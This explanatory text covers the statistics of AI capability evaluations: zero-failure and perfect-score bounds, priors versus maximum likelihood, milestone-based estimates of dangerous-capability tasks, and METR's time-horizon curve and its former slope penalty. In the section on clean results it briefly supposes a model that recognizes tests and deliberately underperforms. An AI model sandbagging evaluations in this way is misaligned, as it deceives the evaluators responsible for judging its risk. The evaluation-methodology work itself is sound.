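Most examples so far have mixed passes with failures, but many tests produce only one or the other. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an unchanged small coding agent eight times on each of 128 programming tasks. The agent failed all eight attempts at 83 tasks and passed all eight at 10, leaving 35 with mixed results. If the agent had a one-in-five chance on every task, roughly the average for such a small model, it would fail all eight attempts at only about 21 of the 128.

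Both estimation methods have problems when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The ML estimate of a success rate is exactly 0 or 1, and the ML estimate of ability on an unbounded scale is infinite. The MAP estimate may also be at one of these extremes, or it may be a less extreme value that depends mostly on the prior.

### Ten failures in ten attempts

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a task. The likelihood is (1 − θ)¹⁰, which is highest at θ = 0, so the ML estimate is zero. The usual standard error, the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the raw success rate, is also zero. But a model with a true success rate of 0.05 would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 would do so 35% of the time, so the two zeros should not be read as certainty that the model can never do the task.

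An upper bound is more useful. The evaluator solves (1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.05 to find the value of θ at which ten straight failures would have a probability of 5%. This gives a one-sided 95% bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 0.26. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson ranges given earlier for The Last Ones allow 2.5% at each end, so for 0 passes in 10 the range would reach 0.31.

For longer tests, the one-sided bound after n failures is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical statistics paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gives 0.30 for ten attempts, which is a little too high, and 0.030 for a hundred, where the exact bound is 0.0295.

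Ten failures are therefore not quite enough to conclude with 95% confidence that θ is below a threshold of 0.25. An evaluator would need 11 straight failures for that, 59 for a threshold of 0.05 and 299 for 0.01.

A prior doesn't necessarily move the MAP estimate away from zero. The next table shows the posterior after ten failures under four priors, including the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), a standard default that puts extra density near 0 and 1.

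| Prior | MAP estimate | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.24 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 0 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 10) | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.21 |

After ten failures in ten trials, a uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 11) posterior, whose density is highest at zero and whose mean is 1/12, or 0.083. The MAP estimate is zero for every beta prior whose first parameter is 1 or less, regardless of the prior's weight, because such a prior adds no imaginary passes. If the MAP estimate is computed on the log-odds scale instead, the uniform prior gives 1/12. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore place the model below the threshold on the probability scale and above it on the log-odds scale.

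ML and MAP can still give different estimates after ten failures if the prior favors higher success rates. The Beta(6, 6) prior from the previous section represents an earlier model that passed half of its attempts. It adds five imaginary passes and five imaginary failures, so the MAP estimate after ten real failures is 5/20, or 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, the MAP estimate would stay above it until the new model had failed 15 times in a row.

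The upper bound also depends on the prior, though less strongly. The bound of 0.24 under the uniform prior equals the exact bound for 11 failures, so this prior has the effect of one extra failed attempt. This changes the conclusion at a threshold of 0.25, because the exact bound for ten failures is just above 0.25.

### How often standard intervals miss

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the usual error bars perform in short tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies reporting an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors when the sample is large. The researchers drew 100 true success rates uniformly from the range 0 to 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

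A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of tests. With 100 questions, the standard interval contained it in only 92.5%, and coverage was worse in shorter tests. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected coverage is about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3.

Much of this shortfall comes from tests in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. In the ten-question simulation, about 18% of tests should end this way. The interval then has zero width and cannot contain the true rate unless that rate is exactly 0 or 1. For a model with a true rate of 0.05, ten attempts produce a zero-width interval 60% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most 40% of the time.

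The same problem occurs in real tests. Bowyer and colleagues calculated standard intervals for several models on a 20-question test of tool use, in which a model must spell out words with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 1. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, doesn't help because resampling ten failures always gives ten failures.

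They recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate value of θ instead of at the raw rate. For 0 passes in 10, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.28. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary, but an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger may not mind the extra width.

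The main simulation favored the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. The true rates for dangerous capabilities may be distributed quite differently, with most models near zero on a hard task. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally did not fall below that of the standard interval. This supports choosing the Bayesian interval over the standard one, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian interval is reliable, because the standard interval's own coverage is poor.

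### Splitting a task into milestones

If a model never finishes a long task, evaluators can test it on parts of the task. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the task into milestones that the model must pass in order. For each milestone, they prepare a starting state as if the model had already completed everything before it, and run the model ten times from there. They multiply the success rates at the milestones to get the success rate for the whole task.

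The main advantage of testing milestones separately is lower variance. Suppose a task has two milestones and a model passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 full attempts, about 95 would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. Testing each milestone 100 times gives an estimate of the overall rate with about a tenth of the variance.

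Phuong and colleagues put an independent uniform prior on the success rate at each milestone and report an upper bound that the overall rate falls below with 97.5% posterior probability. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the result for a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From each model's forty failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on its success rate for the whole task.

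Independent uniform priors on the milestones favor low success rates for the whole task. A uniform prior has a mean of 1/2, so with four milestones the prior mean for the task's success rate is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, and half of the prior probability lies below 0.025. Dividing the same task into ten milestones would lower the prior mean to about 1 in 1,000, even though the evaluator had learned nothing new about the model.

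After ten failures at each of four milestones, the posterior mean is 1/12 for each milestone and (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 20,700, for the whole task. With a single uniform prior on overall success, forty failures on full runs of the task would have given a posterior mean of 1/42.

These numbers are small mainly because the success rates at the four milestones are multiplied together, not because of the priors. An upper bound calculated without any prior is even lower, at about 1 in 16,600, though a confidence bound doesn't mean the same thing as a posterior bound. This is the largest overall success rate at which forty failures would still have a 2.5% probability, and it occurs when the model's rate is 0.088 at every milestone. Multiplying the rates assumes that a model has to get through all four milestones and that its chance at each is the same as from the prepared state.

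The estimate also depends on treating the milestones as independent. Suppose the evaluator instead assumes that all four milestones share one unknown success rate, with a uniform prior. Before testing, the mean success rate for the whole task is then 1/5, over three times higher than with independent priors. But all forty failures are evidence about the same rate, so the posterior mean drops to about 1 in 149,000, seven times lower than with independent priors.

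In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with the results of complete runs. They used ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times on each complete task, and took 100 samples at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the estimates were good, and the measured success rate was outside the 97.5% interval for only one task.

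An attacker doesn't need to follow the evaluator's milestones, so the same runs were also graded on the final answer alone. With this grading, the measured rate was above the interval's upper bound for seven of the ten tasks and within the interval for the other three.

| Task | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper bound | Measured rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a simple program | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
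| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Work out who gave no present in a gift exchange | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Calculate a volume of freon | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

In the other two misses, the measured rate exceeded the bound by less than two percentage points. A rate measured from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points, so these two may be due to chance. The five in the table are harder to explain by chance. Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimation to models finding routes that the milestones exclude. A model might, for example, fix the errors in a large program in a different order. They chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, so the underestimation could be worse for open-ended tasks.

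Phuong and colleagues have another method for milestones that a model never passes. At each step, an expert looks through a ranked list of the model's possible next actions and picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the first action is good, so twenty trivial steps would reduce it to about one in a million. For the folder puzzles, Højmark and colleagues got an estimate of 0.004 from this method, compared with a measured rate of 0.79.

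### Repeated attempts

An attacker can keep trying, so the overall chance of success can exceed a bound calculated for one attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the forty failures on "Implement paper" to estimate how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task at least once might exceed 1%. They used a 97.5% confidence level and no priors.

The answer depends mainly on how much progress the model loses when it fails. If it has to start over after every failure, the forty failures support a limit of 166 complete tries. When each attempt at a single milestone is counted separately, the limit is 169 attempts using a formula and 185 using a computer-assisted proof. But if the model keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10 attempts. Someone breaking into a network can often keep a stolen password after a later step fails, so the limit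 of 10 may be closer to some real attacks.

All of these limits assume that a model's chance at a milestone never rises above its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. A hidden common cause would break this assumption. Suppose a task has two milestones, and that in 10% of campaigns the model finds an approach that makes every attempt succeed, while in the rest every attempt fails. Testing each milestone separately from fresh starts would show a 10% success rate at each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance that both attempts succeed in a campaign with one attempt at each milestone, but the real chance is 10%.

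### Clean results and rare events

Kaur uses a **likelihood ratio** to measure how much a record of nothing but failures should change an evaluator's mind. The ratio is the probability of that result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

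Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000. If an evaluator tries 520 prompts, the size of a widely used safety test called AdvBench, and sees no harmful response, the likelihood ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

An evaluator who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the probability of the dangerous one at 44%. Kaur calculates that reducing the odds by a factor of ten would take 4,602 clean prompts.

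By the same formula, ten failures at a capability test are 21 times as probable for a model with a true success rate of 0.05 as for one with a rate of 0.30, so they are good evidence against a capability that a model would show often. They are almost useless for distinguishing a rate of 0.02 from a rate of 0.01, since the likelihood ratio is 0.90, close to 1. A Bayesian estimate has the same limit, because such a ratio leaves the posterior almost the same as the prior.

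When trials are correlated, getting the same result every time is even weaker evidence. In the invented family of tasks from the first section, a model's success rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If those rates follow a Beta distribution, ten runs at one randomly chosen task have about a 10% chance of all failing, compared with 0.1% for ten independent trials at a rate of 0.5. An evaluator who generalizes from one task to the whole family could easily mistake a competent model for a weak one.

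Kaur prefers a more discriminating test to adding prompts, because it takes many prompts to gain much evidence about rare events. Suppose a skilled team could get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign by that team would cut the odds of danger by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts in the AdvBench example. But evaluators must try the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability to establish the 90% figure. The figure would also be too high for a model that recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms.

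### Perfect scores

For a simple pass count, the results for ten passes in ten attempts mirror those for ten failures. The ML estimate is 1, the standard error is again zero, and the exact 95% lower bound is 0.74.

Perfect scores already limit what AISI can measure. Mythos Preview succeeded in every run of the six longest tasks in the narrow cyber suite, even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result, it is safer to count this as six passes than as several dozen. With six passes, the exact 95% lower bound on the success rate across tasks of this kind is 0.61.

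That bound is too low to confirm the reliability that AISI reports. In its analysis of the suite, AISI estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A model with an 80% success rate on very long tasks would pass all six about 26% of the time. To show a rate above 80% with 95% confidence, AISI would need the model to pass at least 14 such tasks without a failure.

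The difficulty becomes more severe when evaluators estimate ability instead of a success rate. Item response models, which come from educational testing, place models and tasks on a common scale. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* sets out for AI evaluation, the probability of a pass depends only on the gap between the model's ability A and the task's difficulty d:

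P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(A − d))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time. Each extra unit of ability adds one to the log-odds of passing. For tasks of known difficulty, the slope of the log-likelihood at a given ability is the number of tasks the model passed minus the number expected at that ability. The ML estimate is the ability at which these numbers are equal.

If a model passes all six tasks, the maximum likelihood (ML) estimate of its ability is infinite. A model with any finite ability has some chance of failing each task, so its expected number of passes is always below the six observed. The likelihood therefore keeps rising with ability, although the gain soon becomes tiny. If the six tasks all have difficulty 0, the probability of six passes is 0.47 at an ability of 2, 0.90 at 4 and 0.99 at 6. For a model that fails all six, the ML estimate is minus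 infinity.

Fitting a logistic curve can also fail when the results are mixed. Suppose a model passes every task of up to 4 hours and fails every task of 8 hours or more. Any curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 between those lengths fits well, and a steeper curve always fits better, so the ML estimate of the slope is infinite. The 50% time horizon could be anywhere between 4 and 8 hours. Statisticians call this **separation**, because task length separates the passes from the failures perfectly.

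Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had near-perfect results on the longest tasks AISI gave them, so AISI couldn't establish how quickly either model's reliability would fall on longer tasks, and the upper error bars on their time horizons were large. When AISI ran the tests without the token cap, success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". AISI therefore keeps the cap, which also makes the models comparable.

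### Keeping the estimate finite

A prior on ability stops the MAP estimate from running off to infinity. Let the prior be normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Its logarithm falls in proportion to A², while the logarithm of the likelihood can never rise above zero, so the posterior must have a peak at a finite ability. For six passes on tasks of difficulty 0, the peak is where

6/(1 + e^A) = A/s²

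The left side is the expected number of failures for a model with ability A. The right side is the pull of the prior, which weakens as s grows.

Bock and Mislevy (1982) instead used the posterior mean, which psychometricians call the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate. It is also finite under a normal prior. After a perfect score, it is higher than the MAP estimate because the likelihood hardly rules out very high abilities, which gives the posterior a long upper tail.

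Warm (1989) and Firth (1993) got finite estimates by correcting a bias in ML. In small samples, ML estimates on the log-odds scale tend to be too extreme. In many common statistical models, multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the test distinguishes between nearby abilities, removes most of this bias. The Fisher information falls towards zero at very high abilities, where an AI model would pass everything, so the product peaks at a finite ability.

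For a Rasch model with known difficulties, Warm's and Firth's corrections give the same ability estimate, which is also the MAP estimate under the Jeffreys prior. When all tasks are equally hard, the correction amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to the results. Six passes in six attempts become 6.5 in 7, and the ten failures from earlier become 0.5 passes in 11, a pass rate of 0.045.

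The next table compares the methods for a model that passes all six tasks, again with every difficulty set to 0. This case simplifies the AISI result, since the real tasks differ in length and presumably in difficulty.

| Method | Estimated ability | Implied success rate on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ML | infinite | 1 |
| Warm or Firth | 2.56 | 0.929 |
| MAP, prior s = 1 | 1.29 | 0.785 |
| EAP, prior s = 1 | 1.36 | 0.796 |
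| MAP, prior s = 2 | 2.26 | 0.906 |
| EAP, prior s = 2 | 2.59 | 0.930 |
| MAP, prior s = 5 | 3.68 | 0.975 |
| EAP, prior s = 5 | 5.31 | 0.995 |

With a threshold of 80% reliability, the narrowest prior puts the model just below the threshold, and the wider ones put it above. Every row uses the same trial results, so they can't show which prior is right. The estimate also depends on where the prior is centred. An evaluator who expected an ability of −2, equivalent to a success rate of 12% on these tasks, and used s = 1 would get a MAP estimate of only 0.40. This corresponds to a success rate of 60%, even though the model passed every task.

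Warm's and Firth's methods don't use the evaluator's beliefs about the model, so two evaluators with the same results get the same estimate. But that estimate depends heavily on the number of tasks. A perfect score on n equally hard tasks gives an ability of ln(2n + 1), which is 2.56 for six tasks and 4.80 for sixty. When the data for a fitted curve show separation, Firth's correction usually keeps the slope finite, and METR penalizes the slope for a similar purpose.

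If a test contains no task hard enough to make a model fail, none of these methods can establish where the model would begin to fail. Even a few failures on harder tasks would provide an upper limit on the model's ability based on the results rather than the prior.

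## What does a prior do when capability is read off a fitted curve?

When a model passes some tasks and fails others, evaluators can fit a curve that relates success to difficulty and read a measure of capability off it. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which comes from a curve with two parameters. For a single success rate with a Beta prior that has one peak, the MAP estimate lies between the raw rate and that peak, but a prior that pulls one of the curve's two parameters towards zero can raise the capability estimate. METR used such a prior in its published figures until March 2026.

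### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The tasks fall into about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. To set a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no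 usable times, and METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times. A March 2026 research note from METR gives the typical number as eight, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results, gives six. METR records the share of attempts that pass and fits a logistic curve to these shares. For a task of length t, the curve predicts a success rate of

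p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The parameter h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, so it is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 80% at

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a slope of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

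METR chooses h and β to maximize a weighted log-likelihood,

ℓ = Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where S is the share of attempts that passed and the sum runs over all tasks. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the family's size, so 16 similar tasks count for 4 and not for 16. Nguyen and Fithian point out that without the weights this would be exactly maximum likelihood for independent runs. Runs of the same task are far from independent, but the formula uses only the share of passes, so running a task more often doesn't give it more weight.

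METR fits each AI model separately. To get a 95% interval, it resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and repeats the fit for each resampled dataset.

Even at a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

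### A penalty that was a prior

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software didn't maximize ℓ. It maximized

C × ℓ − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization, and they often add one deliberately to keep estimates from becoming extreme. METR describes this one as a mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models.

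The penalty is equivalent to a prior. If an evaluator believes that β follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the logarithm of that prior is −β²/(2s²) plus a constant. Adding it to the log-likelihood gives a log posterior of

ℓ − β²/(2s²)

Dividing METR's formula by C gives ℓ − β²/C, which peaks at the same values of h and β. When s² = C/2, this is the log posterior, up to a constant, under a zero-mean normal prior on β with variance s². METR had therefore been publishing MAP estimates, and the correction replaced them with ML estimates.

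If the slope were zero, a model would be as likely to finish a 20-hour task as a one-second task. That seems a poor centre for a prior, and METR's note calls shrinking the slope towards zero "not well motivated". A penalty can help when task length perfectly separates a model's passes from its failures, because the ML slope is then infinite. But METR's penalty flattened every model's curve, including the curves of models with plenty of mixed results.

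The strength of the penalty depends on both C and how the software scales the data weights. With C = 10 and unscaled weights, s is about 2.2, which looks too wide to matter when slopes are around 0.6. Under METR's weighting, 230 tasks in 80 families have a total weight of at most about 136. Suppose the total is 120, and the software first rescales the weights to sum to one. The log-likelihood becomes 120 times smaller, but the penalty stays the same size. This is equivalent to keeping the original weights and reducing the variance of the prior from 5 to about 0.04, which reduces s from 2.2 to 0.2.

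Suppose the data alone give a slope of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.08. By the shrinkage formula for normal distributions, the prior with s = 2.2 leaves the slope at 0.70, while the prior with s = 0.2 reduces it to about 0.61. METR's note gives the log-likelihood only up to a constant factor, but the horizons changed by up to 20%, which suggests that the prior was closer to the one with s = 0.2.

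Normally, a prior loses influence as data accumulate. But if the weights are rescaled to always sum to one, adding tasks doesn't increase the total weight of the data, so the prior's penalty is as strong with 2,000 tasks as with 200.

METR left the penalty in its code for convenience but raised C to 100,000. Even with rescaled weights, this corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of about 20, so the results are practically the same as maximum likelihood estimates.

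### Why shrinking the slope lengthened the horizon

The penalty made the slope smaller, as a prior centred on zero should. It also changed h, even though it did not apply to h directly, because the software fits both parameters to the same results.

At the best fit, changing h slightly must not improve the score. The penalty doesn't contain h, so this condition is the same with or without it:

Σ w(S − p) = 0

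The weighted number of passes that the curve predicts must equal the number observed. If the slope gets flatter, the curve can't simply drop, because it would then predict too few passes. It has to rotate, predicting fewer passes on short tasks and more on long ones. To a rough approximation, it rotates around the model's average success rate, p, at the average log length of the tasks, x. The 50% horizon is then given by

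ln(horizon) ≈ x + logit(p)/β

where logit(p) is the log-odds of success.

If a model succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, its log-odds of success at that length are 1.386. If the curve rotates around this point, a slope of 0.7 gives a horizon of 7.2 times 15 minutes, or about 109 minutes. A slope of 0.6 gives 10.1 times 15 minutes, or about 151 minutes. Reducing the slope by 14% therefore lengthens the horizon by 39%.

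The next table repeats the calculation for weaker models. All times are in minutes.

| Success rate at 15 minutes | 50% horizon, slope 0.7 | 50% horizon, slope 0.6 | 80% horizon, slope 0.7 | 80% horizon, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 109 | 151 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 62 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

A flatter slope lengthens the 50% horizon of a model that succeeds more than half the time at the pivot and shortens it for one that succeeds less than half the time. METR found the same pattern when it compared its old and corrected results. The penalty had tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with less effect on models in between. It had also generally lowered 80% horizons, with larger errors for earlier models. In the table, too, the weakest model's 80% horizon changes most, falling by half.

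The exact pivot differs from model to model. For a small change in slope, it is the average log length of the tasks, weighted toward those where the model's predicted success rate is near one half. The further a horizon is from the pivot, the more it moves when the slope changes. Making the slope 10% flatter raises a horizon at 4 times the pivot length by 17%, and one at 50 times the pivot length by 54%. A strong model's horizon is near the longest tasks in the suite, so there are few longer tasks to constrain the curve.

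This prior made an evaluator with a danger threshold more likely to classify the model as dangerous. Suppose removing the penalty cuts a model's 50% horizon by 20%, from 15 hours to 12. With a threshold of 14 hours, the model would count as dangerous under MAP but not under ML. In the earlier examples with pass counts, a prior that peaked at a success rate of zero had the opposite effect, keeping the MAP estimate below the threshold for longer. An evaluator who wants to be sceptical about a model's horizon has to put the prior on h, or at least refit the curve without the prior to see which way the horizon moves.

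ML has its own distortion, which also comes from the slope. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicted 50%. ML therefore favors a flatter curve, which avoids these large losses.

METR tested the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon (the longest task the model has an even chance of completing) fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore add hours to the ML estimate of the 50% horizon.

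### Shrinking towards a shared slope

The average slope of all AI models is a more natural centre for a prior on the slope than zero. METR tried the average after correcting the mistake. It pulled each model's slope towards the average with increasing force and measured how well the curves predicted results left out of the fit. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, so METR took it to its limit, where every model has the same slope and only h differs.

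METR then compared this shared-slope curve with a range of alternatives in a leave-one-family-out test. For every combination of AI model and task family, it fitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family, predicted the model's success rate on each of the missing tasks, and scored the predictions. Leaving out whole families matters because a model's results on one task reveal a lot about its results on a near-copy.

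The shared slope scored best on both squared error and log-likelihood. METR interprets this to mean that estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

METR's figures imply that the shared slope lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours under ML to about 8 hours 20 minutes, and raises its 80% horizon from 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 35 minutes. The shared slope is about 0.84, while the model's own ML slope is about 0.6. Compared with ML, a prior centred on zero flattens the curve and raises the 50% horizon above 12 hours, while a prior centred on the average slope steepens the curve and lowers the 50% horizon.

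The test is good evidence that the shared slope predicts better on average, but weaker evidence about the longest horizons. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody can check the far end of a strong model's curve against results. The shared slope also fixes every model's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so it can't represent a model that is unusually reliable for its level of ability.

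Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026. They split the task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions on 12 measures. Two kinds of measure tested the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the estimated horizon and passes on longer ones. The shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12.

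Nguyen and Fithian also improved on the shared slope by relaxing the assumption that difficulty is a straight-line function of log task length. Both of METR's versions make this assumption, which makes the step from 3 minutes to 30 as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one flexible curve to the data for all AI models. The curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than the next tenfold increase.

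Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate version is an item response model, which also estimates a separate difficulty for each task. A task's difficulty is the value expected for its length, plus a departure shared by its family, plus a departure of its own. They fit the overall model by maximum likelihood, which estimates how large these departures tend to be and so sets the width of the prior on task difficulty. The prior then shrinks the individual estimates, pulling the difficulty of a task with extreme results back towards what is typical for its length.

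Both of the more flexible statistical models had better average scores than the shared-slope model on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AI models, the fitted curves are nearly the same as the shared-slope curve, so an evaluator judging a new frontier model would gain little from the extra flexibility.

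### What an 80% horizon means

A developer worried about dangerous capabilities may care more about tasks that a model completes reliably than those it completes half the time. The 80% horizon is harder to estimate than the 50% horizon, partly because METR reads both off the same curve. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately. As METR noted in January 2026, a model that gets better at tasks it completes 20% of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This happens because extra passes on long tasks flatten the curve.

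When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, "80% horizon" can also mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has that chance on a task picked at random.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 2 hours and its slope on tasks of known difficulty is 1. On tasks of average difficulty, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Suppose also that half of all tasks are as hard as average tasks five times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks a fifth as long. On 30-minute tasks, the model would pass 95% of the easy half and 44% of the hard half, an average of 70%. Its 80% horizon on randomly chosen tasks is about 14 or 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon is still 2 hours, because at that length the easy tasks raise the average pass rate exactly as much as the hard tasks lower it.

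The figure for randomly chosen tasks is the relevant one for predicting success on the next task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate it from their item response model by averaging over the spread of difficulties. METR's curve comes close to it without an explicit calculation, because METR fits the curve to easy and hard tasks together, and this mixture flattens the curve.

Bayesian refits of METR's data, which put priors on all the unknown quantities, disagree widely about 80% horizons. One estimated the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR's original figure was around 15 minutes. Another refit, by a statistician who works with METR, also used randomly chosen tasks, but its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's.

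Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two refits treat errors in the recorded task lengths. If an expert guesses that a task takes 1 hour and it really takes 4, AI models will fail it more often than expected from its recorded length. The refit with the very short horizons counted such errors as real variation in difficulty, while the other handled estimated lengths separately. The public data contain only one recorded length per task, so it is hard to tell how much of the scatter is error, and the prior therefore strongly influences the answer.

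Horizons at reliabilities above 80% are even harder to measure. METR estimates in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the entire suite contains. The share of broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%, since broken tasks alone could otherwise keep every model's success rate below 99%.

### The penalty compared with other uncertainties

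Removing the penalty cut horizons by up to 20%, but several other reasonable changes to METR's analysis have effects at least as large. The next table lists METR's estimates of these effects.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
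| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0 to 50% |
| Choosing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction | Not given separately |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates of 15 and 12 hours in the threshold example are both well inside that interval. On a logarithmic scale, the 20% cut from 15 to 12 hours is about a third as large as a twofold change.

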